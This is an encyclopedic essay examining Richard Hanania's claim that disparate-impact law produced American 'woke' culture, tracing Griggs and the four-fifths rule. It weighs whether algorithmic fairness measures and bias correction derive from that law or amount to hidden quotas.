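# Richard Hanania and other anti-DEI critics of algorithmic fairness

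## Disparate-impact law and Hanania's account of its effects

Richard Hanania is an American political commentator, trained in law, who argues that the progressive culture of American companies, universities and government agencies grew out of civil-rights law. He puts the most blame on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and its user cannot adequately justify it. He made the argument in a 2021 essay and expanded it in his book *The Origins of Woke* (2023). Other opponents of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes share much of his view of the law, including Gail Heriot, a law professor at the University of San Diego, and Christopher Rufo, a Manhattan Institute activist who puts more of the blame on radical ideas. Some anti-DEI writers have since used the argument against algorithmic fairness, the research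 and practice that defines, measures and reduces unfair differences in how automated systems treat people. Hanania's own writing on AI is mostly about the models' political leanings.

A month before the book appeared, the Huffington Post revealed that Hanania had written racist and sexist pieces for far-right websites under a pseudonym around 2010. He responded with a post disavowing those views. Robert VerBruggen recounts both events in the Washington Examiner's *Reviewed* (2023).

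### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The obvious violation is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of one of those characteristics, as when a manager rejects an applicant for being black. The U.S. Supreme Court introduced disparate impact into the law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971).

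Duke Power had long reserved its better jobs for white workers. On the day Title VII took effect, in July 1965, the company began requiring new employees in every department except Labor to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. White applicants met these requirements far more often than black applicants, many of whom had attended segregated schools. A lower court found that the company had not intended to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. Duke Power had not seriously studied whether the requirements predicted performance, and employees hired without a diploma or a test were doing their jobs well and winning promotion. The Court held that an employer, even one with good intentions, can keep a practice that shuts out a protected group only by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice is job-related and needed.

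The opinion is narrower than its reputation suggests. Chief Justice Burger wrote that tests are "obviously" useful and that Congress had not told anyone to prefer the less qualified. A test only had to "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". Defenders of the doctrine still describe it this way. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reduces it to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) applies that question to software that scores job applicants.

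The legal objection is that Congress considered and rejected this reading in 1964. Heriot discussed this history with Hanania in *The Law that Banned Everything*. While Congress was debating the bill, an Illinois hearing officer ruled that a Motorola hiring test was illegal because more white than black applicants passed it. Supporters of the bill insisted that Title VII would not ban tests on that ground. Senator Tower won a clause protecting professionally developed ability tests, and Senator Dirksen added language about intent, which Hubert Humphrey accepted as already implicit in the word "discriminate". In Griggs, the Court deferred to the EEOC, which took the testing clause to cover only job-related tests. Heriot thinks this let the statute's general purpose override its words. The Court reasoned that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, and that a neutral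 test can "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination.

After the Supreme Court weakened the disparate-impact doctrine in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), Congress responded by writing it into the statute through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act's stated purposes, in the text on the EEOC website, include codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as Griggs had used them. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Antidiscrimination Legislation (Update 2a)* says this put the burden of persuading the court back on the employer. An employer who meets that burden can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative and the employer refuses to adopt it. Such an alternative must serve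 the same purpose with a smaller group disparity.

Enforcement agencies also wanted a quick screen for suspicious cases, and guidelines issued in 1978 gave them the four-fifths rule. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2024, but Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a plan to rescind its guidelines. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a single cut-off score selects 60 from one group and 30 from the other. The second group's selection rate is 50% of the first's, and 48 of its members would have to be selected to reach the 80% threshold. Falling short does not make the cut-off illegal, since an employer can defend it by showing that the score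 predicts job performance.

### Hanania's argument

In his June 2021 essay *Woke Institutions is Just Civil Rights Law*, Hanania defines "wokeness" by three components: a belief that disparities are caused by discrimination, limits on speech that might challenge that belief, and a bureaucracy to enforce both. He links the belief to disparate-impact law and the speech limits to hostile-environment law, under which offensive conduct counts as discrimination once it is "severe or pervasive" enough. He identifies the bureaucracy as the human resources (HR) department.

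The speech component depends on a point Hanania takes from the law professor Eugene Volokh, that an employer is legally responsible for the combined effect of everything its employees say. One crude joke or political remark will rarely create a hostile environment, but many might, and managers can't tell in advance how many are too many. A prudent employer therefore forbids remarks that would be lawful on their own.

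Hanania considers the text of the 1964 Act fairly innocuous and blames what courts and agencies made of it. In his account, Congress banned discrimination without defining it, and disparate impact then stretched the term to cover almost everything an employer does. Heriot used to offer $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any group. Requiring a college degree favours Unitarians over Baptists, and requiring experience in the doughnut trade favours Cambodian Americans. She thought left-handedness might be an exception until she learned that some ethnic groups train their children out of it.

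If nearly every practice is suspect and the government can pursue only a few, officials choose whom to pursue. In the book's summary, "everything is illegal and the government will decide which violations it goes after". Hanania's example is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that told its staff in September 2020 to keep politics out of work. The New York Times soon ran articles about the company's treatment of black employees and about pay gaps, in which lawyers commented on its legal exposure. The newspaper acknowledged that the pay figures did not control for experience or education. The EEOC did not sue in this example, so it illustrates the fear of selective enforcement better than it illustrates selective enforcement.

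Firms afraid of legal trouble copied each other because courts and regulators often judged an employer by whether it followed its industry's "best practices". Once one company adopted a diversity training, its competitors took a risk by going without it. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes the result as a ratchet: every company wants to look at least as committed as the average, and the average keeps rising. Employers also have a financial reason to conform. Robin Hanson, summarising the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, singles out a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that let winning plaintiffs, but not winning defendants, recover their legal fees. Employers also run a legal risk if they hire too few minority workers and another if they openly prefer them, which Hanania thinks drives them to favour minority applicants covertly.

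Employers need permanent staff to keep up with shifting standards. Hanania relies on the sociologists Frank Dobbin and John Sutton, who surveyed 279 public, for-profit and non-profit organisations. The share with an HR office rose from under 30% in 1955 to 70% by 1985, and the share with an equal-opportunity or affirmative-action office rose from zero in 1967 to 40% by 1985. Dobbin and Sutton traced the growth to American regulation, which sets broad goals and leaves employers to guess how to comply. In France, where the state tends to issue direct mandates, firms spend much less effort on in-house compliance staff. Hanania opposes quotas, but he concludes that if Washington had simply imposed them, compliance would have been easier and the offices unnecessary. Once the offices existed, their staff developed interests of their own, and when the Reagan administration tried to roll back enforcement,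 large companies fought to keep it.

In Hanania's account, culture changes last, after a delay. His main example is the category "Asian American Pacific Islander". The Small Business Administration created it in 1977, but the phrase's use in books rose sharply only around 1989. He thinks disparate impact and the HR office changed American culture in the same way, over a longer period, until people who had grown up under the rules took the assumptions behind them for granted.

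Hanania wants to abolish disparate impact, so that plaintiffs must prove intent. He would also scrap hostile-environment law, or narrow it so that it does not cover political or religious speech, and repeal the executive orders that require affirmative action from federal contractors and agencies. He argued that a president and the courts could do much of this without Congress. President Trump rescinded the main contractor order in 2025, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*.

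The 1991 Act makes disparate-impact doctrine harder to remove in private employment. Hanania argues in his book that the Act specifies burdens of proof for disparate-impact claims without mandating the doctrine itself. VerBruggen, who also wants a narrower law, calls this reading "too clever by at least half" in the Washington Examiner. Hanania also argues that the doctrine may violate equal protection if it pushes employers to make decisions with racial outcomes in mind. VerBruggen thinks one could fairly reply that the doctrine only makes employers give a good reason for practices that work against some groups.

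### How tightly the law binds employers

The first links in Hanania's chain depend on how much employers have to fear, and people with direct experience disagree about this. After his review, Alexander collected responses from dozens of readers. A civil-rights lawyer told him that an employer with a legitimate reason for a requirement wins, that courts are generally hostile to disparate-impact claims, and that lawyers hesitate to bring them. A former EEOC employee said the agency compares hiring rates among a company's actual applicants where records exist, and ideally adjusts for experience. The gaps in this person's cases were rarely subtle. For example, a company might have three male servers across 20 restaurants in an area where men made up 30% of servers.

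Another reader, who had worked at a market research firm, described how the rules can change an employer's hiring without a court judgment. When the EEOC questioned the firm's hiring exam in the 1990s, the firm looked into the cost of the studies needed to validate it and dropped the exam instead of paying for them. Its largest client, in the same position, paid for the studies and kept testing.

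One reader pointed out that the EEOC had filed only 143 discrimination suits in the previous year, 25 of them systemic. Alexander replied that if 20 suits a year hit the roughly 700 American companies with over $1 billion in revenue, a chief executive serving ten years would have about a one-in-three chance of facing one. The 20 is a guess, and the chance is nearer one in four if the suits fall at random. Private plaintiffs and state laws account for far more litigation than the EEOC does. Still, VerBruggen cites a survey in which more than half of employers reported using some kind of pre-hire test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Griggs ended testing in American hiring. Alexander's own explanation seems the most plausible. He suggests that an employer could probably defend most tests in court, but that many would rather not take the risk.

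Some of the book's cases also need checking. In describing a racial harassment suit against Tesla, Hanania repeated the company's statement that workers had used slurs in a friendly way. Alexander found a news report of threats, racist drawings and testimony from two dozen former workers. Hanania still considered the damages absurd, but said he regretted not giving a more balanced summary.

### Did the law cause the culture?

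Alexander thinks *The Origins of Woke* makes a decent case that civil-rights law is bad but hardly any case that the law produced woke culture. His main objection is that *Griggs* was decided in 1971 and the last major statute passed in 1991. Talk of privilege and white supremacy, Black Lives Matter, and other parts of that culture spread much later, between about 2010 and 2015. VerBruggen adds that the change began among students, who did not have to worry about complying with civil-rights law.

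Hanania had granted part of this before anyone reviewed the book. In the 2021 essay, he called the internet and social media the "proximate cause" of the shift and said decades of regulation had prepared the ground. Replying to Alexander, he described the 2010s as "the culture catching up to law" and said that people exaggerate the break. *Where Does 'Wokeness' Come From?*, the book extract in Quillette, likewise argues that the 2010s changed what companies say in public much more than how they manage employees. He also told Alexander that civil-rights law comes closest to the truth as a one-sentence explanation, though such an explanation would be "massively incomplete".

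That position is more defensible but much more limited. "Asian American Pacific Islander" took about 12 years to catch on, while the ideas in Griggs would have needed 40. A theory consistent with either delay cannot predict when a law's effects will appear, and if the internet explains the timing, the law is only a background condition. Alexander doubts even the "Asian American Pacific Islander" example, because he rarely hears anyone use the combined category outside legal contexts.

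Hanania's account also has trouble explaining what motivated the judges and officials. He says they stretched a modest statute into something its authors had disowned, so the outlook that led them to do so must have come before the law they made. Oliver Traldi illustrates this in Quillette's *Civil Rights and Wrongs* with a case in which institutions influenced the courts. Hanania credits Justice Powell with inventing "diversity" as a rationale for racial preferences in Regents of the University of California v. Bakke (1978). Traldi replies that the word already appeared in universities' briefs, especially Harvard's. He also lists things that no regulation seems to require, such as appeals to "lived experience", political tests for art and social-media mobs.

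Some evidence also supports Hanania. In the early 1970s federal officials pressed Columbia and Berkeley into quota-based faculty hiring, which counts against the view that identity politics simply came out of the universities. But he conceded part of the argument about the judges, telling Alexander that guilt over the treatment of black Americans was "the cultural core", and that the law determined what acting on it meant in practice and which other groups were covered in the same way.

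Rufo tries to settle whether the ideology or the law came first with a thought experiment. Given a choice between abolishing the ideology and its activists or the legal provisions that gave them a bureaucracy, he would abolish the ideology, because activists decide how everyone reads the law. His answer shows which change he thinks would do more good now, not which cause came first. The history of gay and transgender rights is better evidence on that question. Alexander points out that these movements made most of their gains with little help from civil-rights law, which did not cover transgender people until 2020. Hanania had set LGBT issues aside in his essay, as a campaign still mostly about explicit differences in treatment.

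The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *The Cultural Contradictions of the Anti-Woke*, argues that Hanania and Rufo both start their histories too late. He counts several "Great Awokenings", including one in the late 1980s and early 1990s and another in the 1920s and early 1930s, well before the Civil Rights Act. He thinks these waves come when too many would-be professionals compete for too few good positions while ordinary people are also doing badly. Yet he agrees with Hanania that DEI offices grew out of HR departments' efforts to comply with vague federal standards, drawing on Dobbin's research. These findings are compatible, because regulation could have created the offices while something else shaped their vocabulary and made them suddenly prominent in 2015.

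Critics also complained that Hanania never explains in the book why groups differ in income or test scores, so he cannot weigh the law's harms against any discrimination it prevents. Hanania told Alexander that he left the subject out on purpose because raising it "would have been a bad strategy" in a political book.

The available evidence from other countries is mostly anecdotal. Hanania suggests that open quotas would have had a limited cultural effect. A Brazilian reader of Alexander's said something similar of Brazil, where a 20% quota in public service met some resistance and then general acceptance. A Canadian who had spent ten years in government HR disagreed, saying that Canada's explicit targets "didn't save us from anything". A reader in Germany wrote that companies there put less effort into representation than American ones do, which fits Hanania's theory. The same reader said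 that almost no German employer uses IQ tests, although no agency there goes after companies for hiring too few women or minorities, so Griggs may not be why American firms avoid them.

Alexander deliberately left foreign cases out of his review. He thinks the culture began in the United States and spread abroad piecemeal, so that countries with almost no black residents held Black Lives Matter marches. If he is right, American law may still have helped start the culture at home, but the culture did not need that law to spread abroad.

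## Whether algorithmic fairness research came from civil-rights law

Hanania used examples from ordinary institutions to argue against disparate impact. In the 2021 essay, he discusses hiring tests, criminal background checks, school discipline and the tests that police and fire departments adjust by sex. The book extract in Quillette is about how companies manage their staff and does not mention algorithms. Other writers have done more to extend the legal argument to software.

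Stefan Padfield, who directs the Free Enterprise Project at the free-market National Center for Public Policy Research, makes the argument most directly. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact* (December 2025), he says that agencies, HR departments, school districts and technology firms now apply disparate impact by default instead of treating it as a contested legal theory. When they call for a "bias audit" of an AI system, he argues, they are in effect asking its developers to equalise group outcomes. In his example, a hiring model selects more white and Asian applicants than black and Latino ones because of objective qualifications. The model scores poorly on a fairness metric, so the developers adjust the data or the outputs, which puts a racial preference into the code. He says the same metrics then spread to lending and criminal justice, where they look like neutral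 technical standards. Padfield therefore wanted the 2025 federal order on "woke AI" to explicitly prohibit the use of disparate impact.

He credits Heriot, without citing a particular article, with showing that the doctrine became a tool for "coercive social engineering". In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), she mainly objects that the EEOC can pick its targets because almost every job qualification has a disparate impact. She told Hanania she was not sure the agency had ever brought a disparate-impact case on behalf of whites or men.

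Heriot's premise that nearly every criterion favours some group applies easily to software, since a model that ranks applicants by their qualifications will reproduce any group gaps in those qualifications. The premise gives less support to Padfield's statement that disparate impact often requires institutions to alter outcomes until all groups are equal, because if the premise is true, no employer could meet that requirement. The law also allows a defence of business necessity.

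Some defenders of disparate impact link the doctrine to AI just as openly. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) presents disparate impact as critical to holding AI systems accountable, and the law professor Ralph Richard Banks (2026) wants to strengthen it "for the algorithmic age". Legislators have also tried to write it into law. A critic on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy objected that the proposed American Privacy Rights Act counted disparate impact as a form of algorithmic harm. These examples show that advocates and legislators want to apply the doctrine to AI, but whether the research came from the doctrine depends on what the researchers were measuring.

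### Three measures of fairness

Most of the argument is about group fairness, which means comparing statistics across groups. In the notation used here, A is a person's group, Y is the outcome of interest (1 if it happens, 0 if not), R is the model's score, and D is the yes-or-no decision based on that score.

Equal selection rates mean that the model selects the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

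Equal error rates mean that people with the same actual outcome run the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. This has to hold for false positives and for false negatives:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Calibration means that a score can be taken at face value in every group. Of the people who score 0.7, for instance, 70% should turn out to have the outcome:

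P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Equal selection rates is the only fairness measure that resembles the legal test, and the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. Its formula omits Y, so it does not measure whether the people selected would have done the job well. In a lawsuit, that question comes up later, when the employer argues business necessity.

These measures generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a model gives every defendant either an 80% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and these figures are correct in both groups. In group A, 50 of 100 people get the high score, and 40 of them reoffend, as do 10 of the 50 with the low score. In group B, 20 of 100 people get the high score, and 16 of them reoffend, as do 16 of the 80 with the low score. The base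 rates are therefore 50% and 32%.

The model is perfectly calibrated, but if a court flags everyone with the high score, it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Among people who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 4 of 68 in group B (about 6%). It misses 20% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B.

The unequal error rates follow from arithmetic. Write p for the base rate and v for the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then, in each group:

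false positive rate ÷ true positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v]

Calibration makes v 80% in both groups. Since p differs, the right-hand side differs too, so the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. A model that never made mistakes would avoid this problem, but it would still flag the groups at different rates, because it would flag exactly the people who reoffend. The court could equalise those rates only by flagging some people who would not reoffend or missing some who would.

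Padfield's hiring model would fail a test of equal selection rates, but it could pass a calibration test if the qualifications predict performance equally well in every group. So his objection applies to one kind of fairness measure, though he writes as if it applied to the whole field.

### Where the measures came from

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) provides the best historical evidence for a legal origin. After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American testing experts began asking whether school and employment tests discriminated, and over the next decade they worked out many of the definitions of fairness that machine-learning researchers use now. But this research began before *Griggs*. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. That year T.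 Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for a subgroup.

A gap in average scores is not bias under Cleary's definition. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence that the test was biased. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

Other researchers thought Cleary's definition was incomplete, because a test can satisfy it and still produce different error rates when base rates differ. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. He also warned against judging fairness by comparing average scores. Darlington then proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Nancy Cole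 proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equalizing both false positive and false negative rates across groups.

Darlington had also listed a definition under which scores have no correlation with group, which is close to equal selection rates, but he did not dwell on it. If these researchers had been translating disparate-impact law into statistics, one would expect them to care most about this definition.

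Most of this work stopped by the end of the 1970s, with no agreement on which definition of fairness to use. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject around 2011 and arrived at several of the same formulas. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe parallels between the two periods and say that researchers had largely overlooked some of the earlier insights, so the machine-learning researchers seem to have rediscovered these ideas more than they inherited them.

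The influence of disparate-impact law is much clearer in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014). They begin with *Griggs* and turn the four-fifths rule into a formula, in which the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's must exceed 0.8. They then show how to check a data set before anyone builds a model from it. Suppose a model selects 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, a ratio of exactly 0.8, which just fails. Someone who guesses "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone rejected will be wrong about 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, an average error of 45%. So if no method can guess people's group from their other data with an average error of 45% or less, every model that uses those data and selects 40% of the minority will pass. They also give methods for altering the data so that nobody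 can predict group membership from them.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that their own formula ignores statistical significance. Developers nevertheless built it into popular fairness toolkits under the name "disparate impact", a practice Watkins, McKenna and Chen criticise in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and showing a disparity is only the first step in a case. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) similarly argues that computer scientists model an idealised version of the doctrine and overlook how far courts have narrowed it.

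The formula also compares the minority with the majority, whereas the federal rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Suppose a model selects 60% of Asian applicants and 40% of white applicants, who are the majority. Under the federal rule, the white rate is 67% of the highest rate, so an agency would flag it. The formula divides the Asian rate by the white rate and gives 1.5, which would not be flagged. Critics who say that fairness work protects only some groups have a better case against this formula than against the text of the rule.

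Padfield is therefore right that developers have built part of disparate-impact law into software. They included the initial screen but not the employer's defence, which in one way strengthens his complaint, because a developer who treats 0.8 as a target may alter a model that an employer could have defended in court.

Legal scholars who considered the whole of disparate impact doctrine worried that it would do too little. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, called it the best hope in existing law for people harmed by data mining, but argued that it would often fail them because employers can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and data mining finds such predictors. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the EEOC, gives the example of Evolv, a company that found employees who lived far from work were more likely to quit. Evolv stopped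 using distance because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept using it. If the law simply required equal outcomes, Barocas and Selbst would have had little reason to worry about such accurate predictors.

### Evidence against a single origin

The law professors and computer scientists were part of a wider movement, which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, attributes to a coalition of civil-rights groups, academics and journalists. In the United States, the coalition also includes progressive legislators and DEI consultants. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and later left the field, thinks people focused on fairness for different reasons. Legal scholars found new problems in established law, companies wanted to avoid liability, computer scientists liked having a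 clean mathematical problem, and journalists found that the public readily understood discrimination.

Narayanan also describes fairness as a "back door for values". Advocates could present redistribution as enforcement of existing law and so seem to avoid a political fight. This resembles Padfield's complaint, although Narayanan wants more ambitious reform of the institutions that use algorithms.

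The field's best-known dispute was about error rates. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had nearly twice the false positive rate for black defendants as for white defendants. Narayanan notes that COMPAS did satisfy calibration, and academics went on to argue about whether unequal error rates mattered. Error rates and calibration both depend on who actually reoffends, which the four-fifths formula leaves out.

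Another line of research does not compare groups at all. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed individual fairness, the requirement that people who are alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. As Feldman and colleagues summarise it, the approach assumes a measure of how similar any two people are and looks for models that give similar people similar outcomes. If d(x, y) is the distance between two people and M is the model, the condition is:

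distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

This is closer to the ban on disparate treatment than to disparate impact. It also has some connection to civil-rights history, since Hutchinson and Mitchell regard Guion's 1966 definition as a special case of it.

Researchers outside the United States were also early to the subject. Feldman and colleagues build on work by Toshihiro Kamishima in Japan, who penalized prejudicial outcomes when training models, and Toon Calders in the Netherlands, who gave different weights to items in the training data. But American law had some influence abroad. In Italy, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini studied the 80% rule as one of a larger class of measures.

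### Origin and validity

Even if all these measures had come from civil-rights law, that would not make them wrong. Cleary asked her question soon after a statute passed, but whether a test underpredicts a group's grades is a matter of fact. The case for or against a measure should depend on what happens when people use it. Requiring equal selection rates can rule out an accurate model. A model trained on biased records can also pass a calibration test. If managers have underrated disabled workers, as in one of Barocas and Selbst's examples, the model may predict the ratings perfectly and still be wrong about how well those workers do their jobs.

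A measure's origin matters more when its authority comes from the law. Federal agencies chose 80% as a rule of thumb for employment cases, and there is no statistical reason to prefer that number. A developer who applies it to loans or medical care needs another reason for using it.

A legal or political origin may also explain which questions people ask. Narayanan points out that the COMPAS debate was mostly about racial disparities, though people could also ask whether courts should detain anyone for crimes they have not yet committed. Similarly, companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

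A tool that scored everyone at random could pass an audit of selection rates. Disparate-impact law has the same gap, because employers don't have to show that a test predicts performance until someone has shown a disparity. A vendor that removes the disparity may never have to show that its product works.

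## Whether correcting algorithmic bias amounts to quotas

A vendor can remove a disparity in more than one way, but critics of fairness work often treat them all as quotas. The lawyer Stewart Baker made the fullest case for that view in *Stealth Quotas*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in October 2022. He first looked into claims that face recognition was biased and found most of them outdated, false or incomplete. He came to think that the campaign against algorithmic bias would spread racial and gender quotas almost everywhere within ten years.

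### Baker's argument

Baker begins with how officials define bias. The Biden White House had just published its blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", and members of both parties on a House committee had backed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act almost unanimously. Although the White House defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" different treatment or impacts, Baker thinks the blueprint left no room for justified ones, because it also said that any disparity that could meaningfully harm a protected group "should be mitigated". The privacy bill listed disparate impact among the harms companies would have to mitigate. Neither text separated the effects of recent, deliberate discrimination from those of history and individual choice, so Baker concludes that the disparity itself had become the offence.

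Machine-learning models often predict better than people do, but in Baker's view nobody can really explain how. He argues that engineers therefore can't remove the illegitimate reasons for a prediction and keep the legitimate ones. They can judge a model only by its outputs, so they have to constrain the outputs. Baker describes two ways to do this. Engineers can train the model on invented data from a "fair" world, such as one where men and women earn the same, or they can penalise it for accurate results that have the wrong demographics.

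Baker imagines a selective college that trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades its students later earned. The model would be very good at picking academic achievers, and he expects it would pick a disproportionate number of Asian applicants. If the designer retrained it to meet a demographic target, it would pick the applicants from each group who were most likely to do well. The class as a whole would do less well, and some applicants would lose a place because of their race.

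The quotas are stealthy because developers impose them before they sell the model. The college sees a product its vendor calls free of bias, and rejected applicants learn only that the computer ranked them too low. Baker suspects many large institutions would like this arrangement, since they care more about avoiding discrimination charges than about having the best workforce or class. The privacy bill would also have shielded them from lawsuits, because it exempted discrimination meant to prevent unlawful discrimination or to diversify a pool of applicants or customers. Congress never passed the bill. Baker expected vendors to build in quotas even without it, as the easiest way to avoid being called biased.

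In a March 2024 New York Post op-ed, reprinted in Legal Insurrection's *Google’s Gemini AI Is Just The Tip Of The ‘Discrimination By Algorithm’*, William Jacobson and Kemberlee Kaye of the Equal Protection Project used the uproar over Google's image generator to return to an earlier complaint about LinkedIn. They wrote that LinkedIn's "Diversity in Recruiting" function manipulated pools of job applicants by race and other group identities. LinkedIn said it wanted people to have equal access to jobs. Jacobson and Kaye do not explain how the function changed a pool or how many applicants it affected, so it is hard to tell whether recruiters were searching more widely or giving some groups a preference.

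### Two ways to reach the same numbers

Go back to the employer with 100 applicants from each of two groups, whose single cut-off score selected 60 from one and 30 from the other. Now suppose there are exactly 90 places. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer has to select x people from the first group and 0.8x from the second:

x + 0.8x = 90, so x = 50 and 0.8x = 40

The simplest way to reach 0.8 is to set a higher cut-off for the first group than for the second. Ten people from the first group then lose their places to ten from the second, solely because of their group. If the score is accurate, the employer loses something too. If the ten who lose out each had a 70% chance of doing the job well, and their replacements each have a 50% chance, the employer should expect two fewer good workers among the 90. Using separate cut-offs in this way is a quota, and a developer could produce the same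 list by training a model to hit 0.8, without writing down a second cut-off.

But suppose the original score gave points for having played a sport that only the first group's schools offered and that has nothing to do with the job. The employer drops the item, scores everyone without regard to group, keeps one cut-off for everybody, and again selects 50 and 40. The first group still has ten fewer places, but this time the people who lost out had been above the cut-off only because of the irrelevant points, and their replacements are at least as likely to do the job well.

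The ratio is 0.8 in both cases, so to tell them apart an auditor would have to check whether one rule applied to everyone and whether the new scores predict performance as well as the old ones. Baker's conclusion holds when the gap reflects real differences in what the model is supposed to predict and the employer has to close it anyway, but not to the extent that the gap comes from mistakes in the score.

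The law professor Pauline Kim draws a similar distinction in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative or wrong data, and correcting it should make a model more accurate. She cites a biased tool that steered more health care to white patients than to equally needy black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Predicting illness directly would fix the error without reserving care for any racial group.

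Societal bias is harder to deal with because the model accurately reproduces real differences. Kim's example is a model that predicts more loan defaults among black borrowers, who earn less because of discrimination in the labour market. She leaves open whether a lender may fairly rely on such a prediction. Baker has a much better case here, since a lender that wants equal approval rates may have to approve riskier loans or turn down safer ones.

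His claim about opacity is weaker. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), Yunsieg Kim (another law professor) and Eisler point out that engineers who can't explain a model can still experiment on it. They can remove an input, retrain the model on more representative data or try a simpler model, and then measure how the disparity changes. If they also measured accuracy, they would find the useless sport item. Nobody can remove one prejudice from a hiring manager and repeat the decision. So constraining a model's outputs isn't the only available remedy, although a given model may have no useless item to find.

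Pauline Kim adds an argument that Baker does not consider. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and several models can predict equally well overall while ranking different people at the top. If no single model is correct, an applicant who would have won under one can't easily claim that the developer took away something they were owed by choosing another. Kim also thinks that revising a process to remove an arbitrary barrier is fundamentally different from preferring one person over another because of race, and should not need the heavy justification that courts demand for affirmative action. She accepts that some other ways of reducing bias are probably illegal.

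An opponent can answer that a developer who picks among equally accurate models by their racial results is still deciding because of race. Banks, Charles and colleagues, who support disparate-impact law, concede the factual part of this in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026). They accept that someone who chooses a model to shrink a racial disparity takes race into account, even though a model can produce that disparity, including through proxies for race, without anyone considering race. They worry that the Supreme Court's increasingly colour-blind reading of the Constitution could forbid even voluntary choices of this kind.

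The employer in the example may also have looked for useless items only because of the gap between 60 and 30, but that motive doesn't make the sport item any more relevant to the job. The search is easiest to defend if the employer would drop a useless item whichever group it favoured.

### What the law requires and what it encourages

Baker describes disparate impact as any outcome in which a protected class receives a smaller share of benefits than its share of the population. Employment law uses a narrower test. In the Leadership Conference report, Bains, a civil-rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, notes that courts compare the people an employer selected with the people who were qualified and available, and that the employer can still argue business necessity. A court might have read the same limits into the privacy bill, but the bill was never enacted, so no court ruled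 on the question.

Bains also writes that Title VII explicitly bans quotas. That slightly overstates the clause, which provides only that employers need not give anyone preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 supports Bains's side better. The act wrote disparate impact into the statute, but it also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which bans the first method in the example. But a plaintiff could propose dropping the sport item as a less discriminatory alternative.

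The Supreme Court added another limit in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost all the top scorers were white and none were black. City officials said they feared a disparate-impact suit. They had not properly examined whether the exam was job-related or whether a better one existed, and the Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed. When designing a test, an employer may still consider how to give people of every race a fair chance.

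All of this answers the claim that the law requires quotas, but it does much less to answer the claim that the law encourages them. VerBruggen (2025) makes the second claim in *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy*, without discussing AI. Like Alexander, he thinks employers give up practices they could defend, even though they win most of the suits they fight. He adds that the safe course is to choose whatever criteria minimise disparities, even if those criteria work less well.

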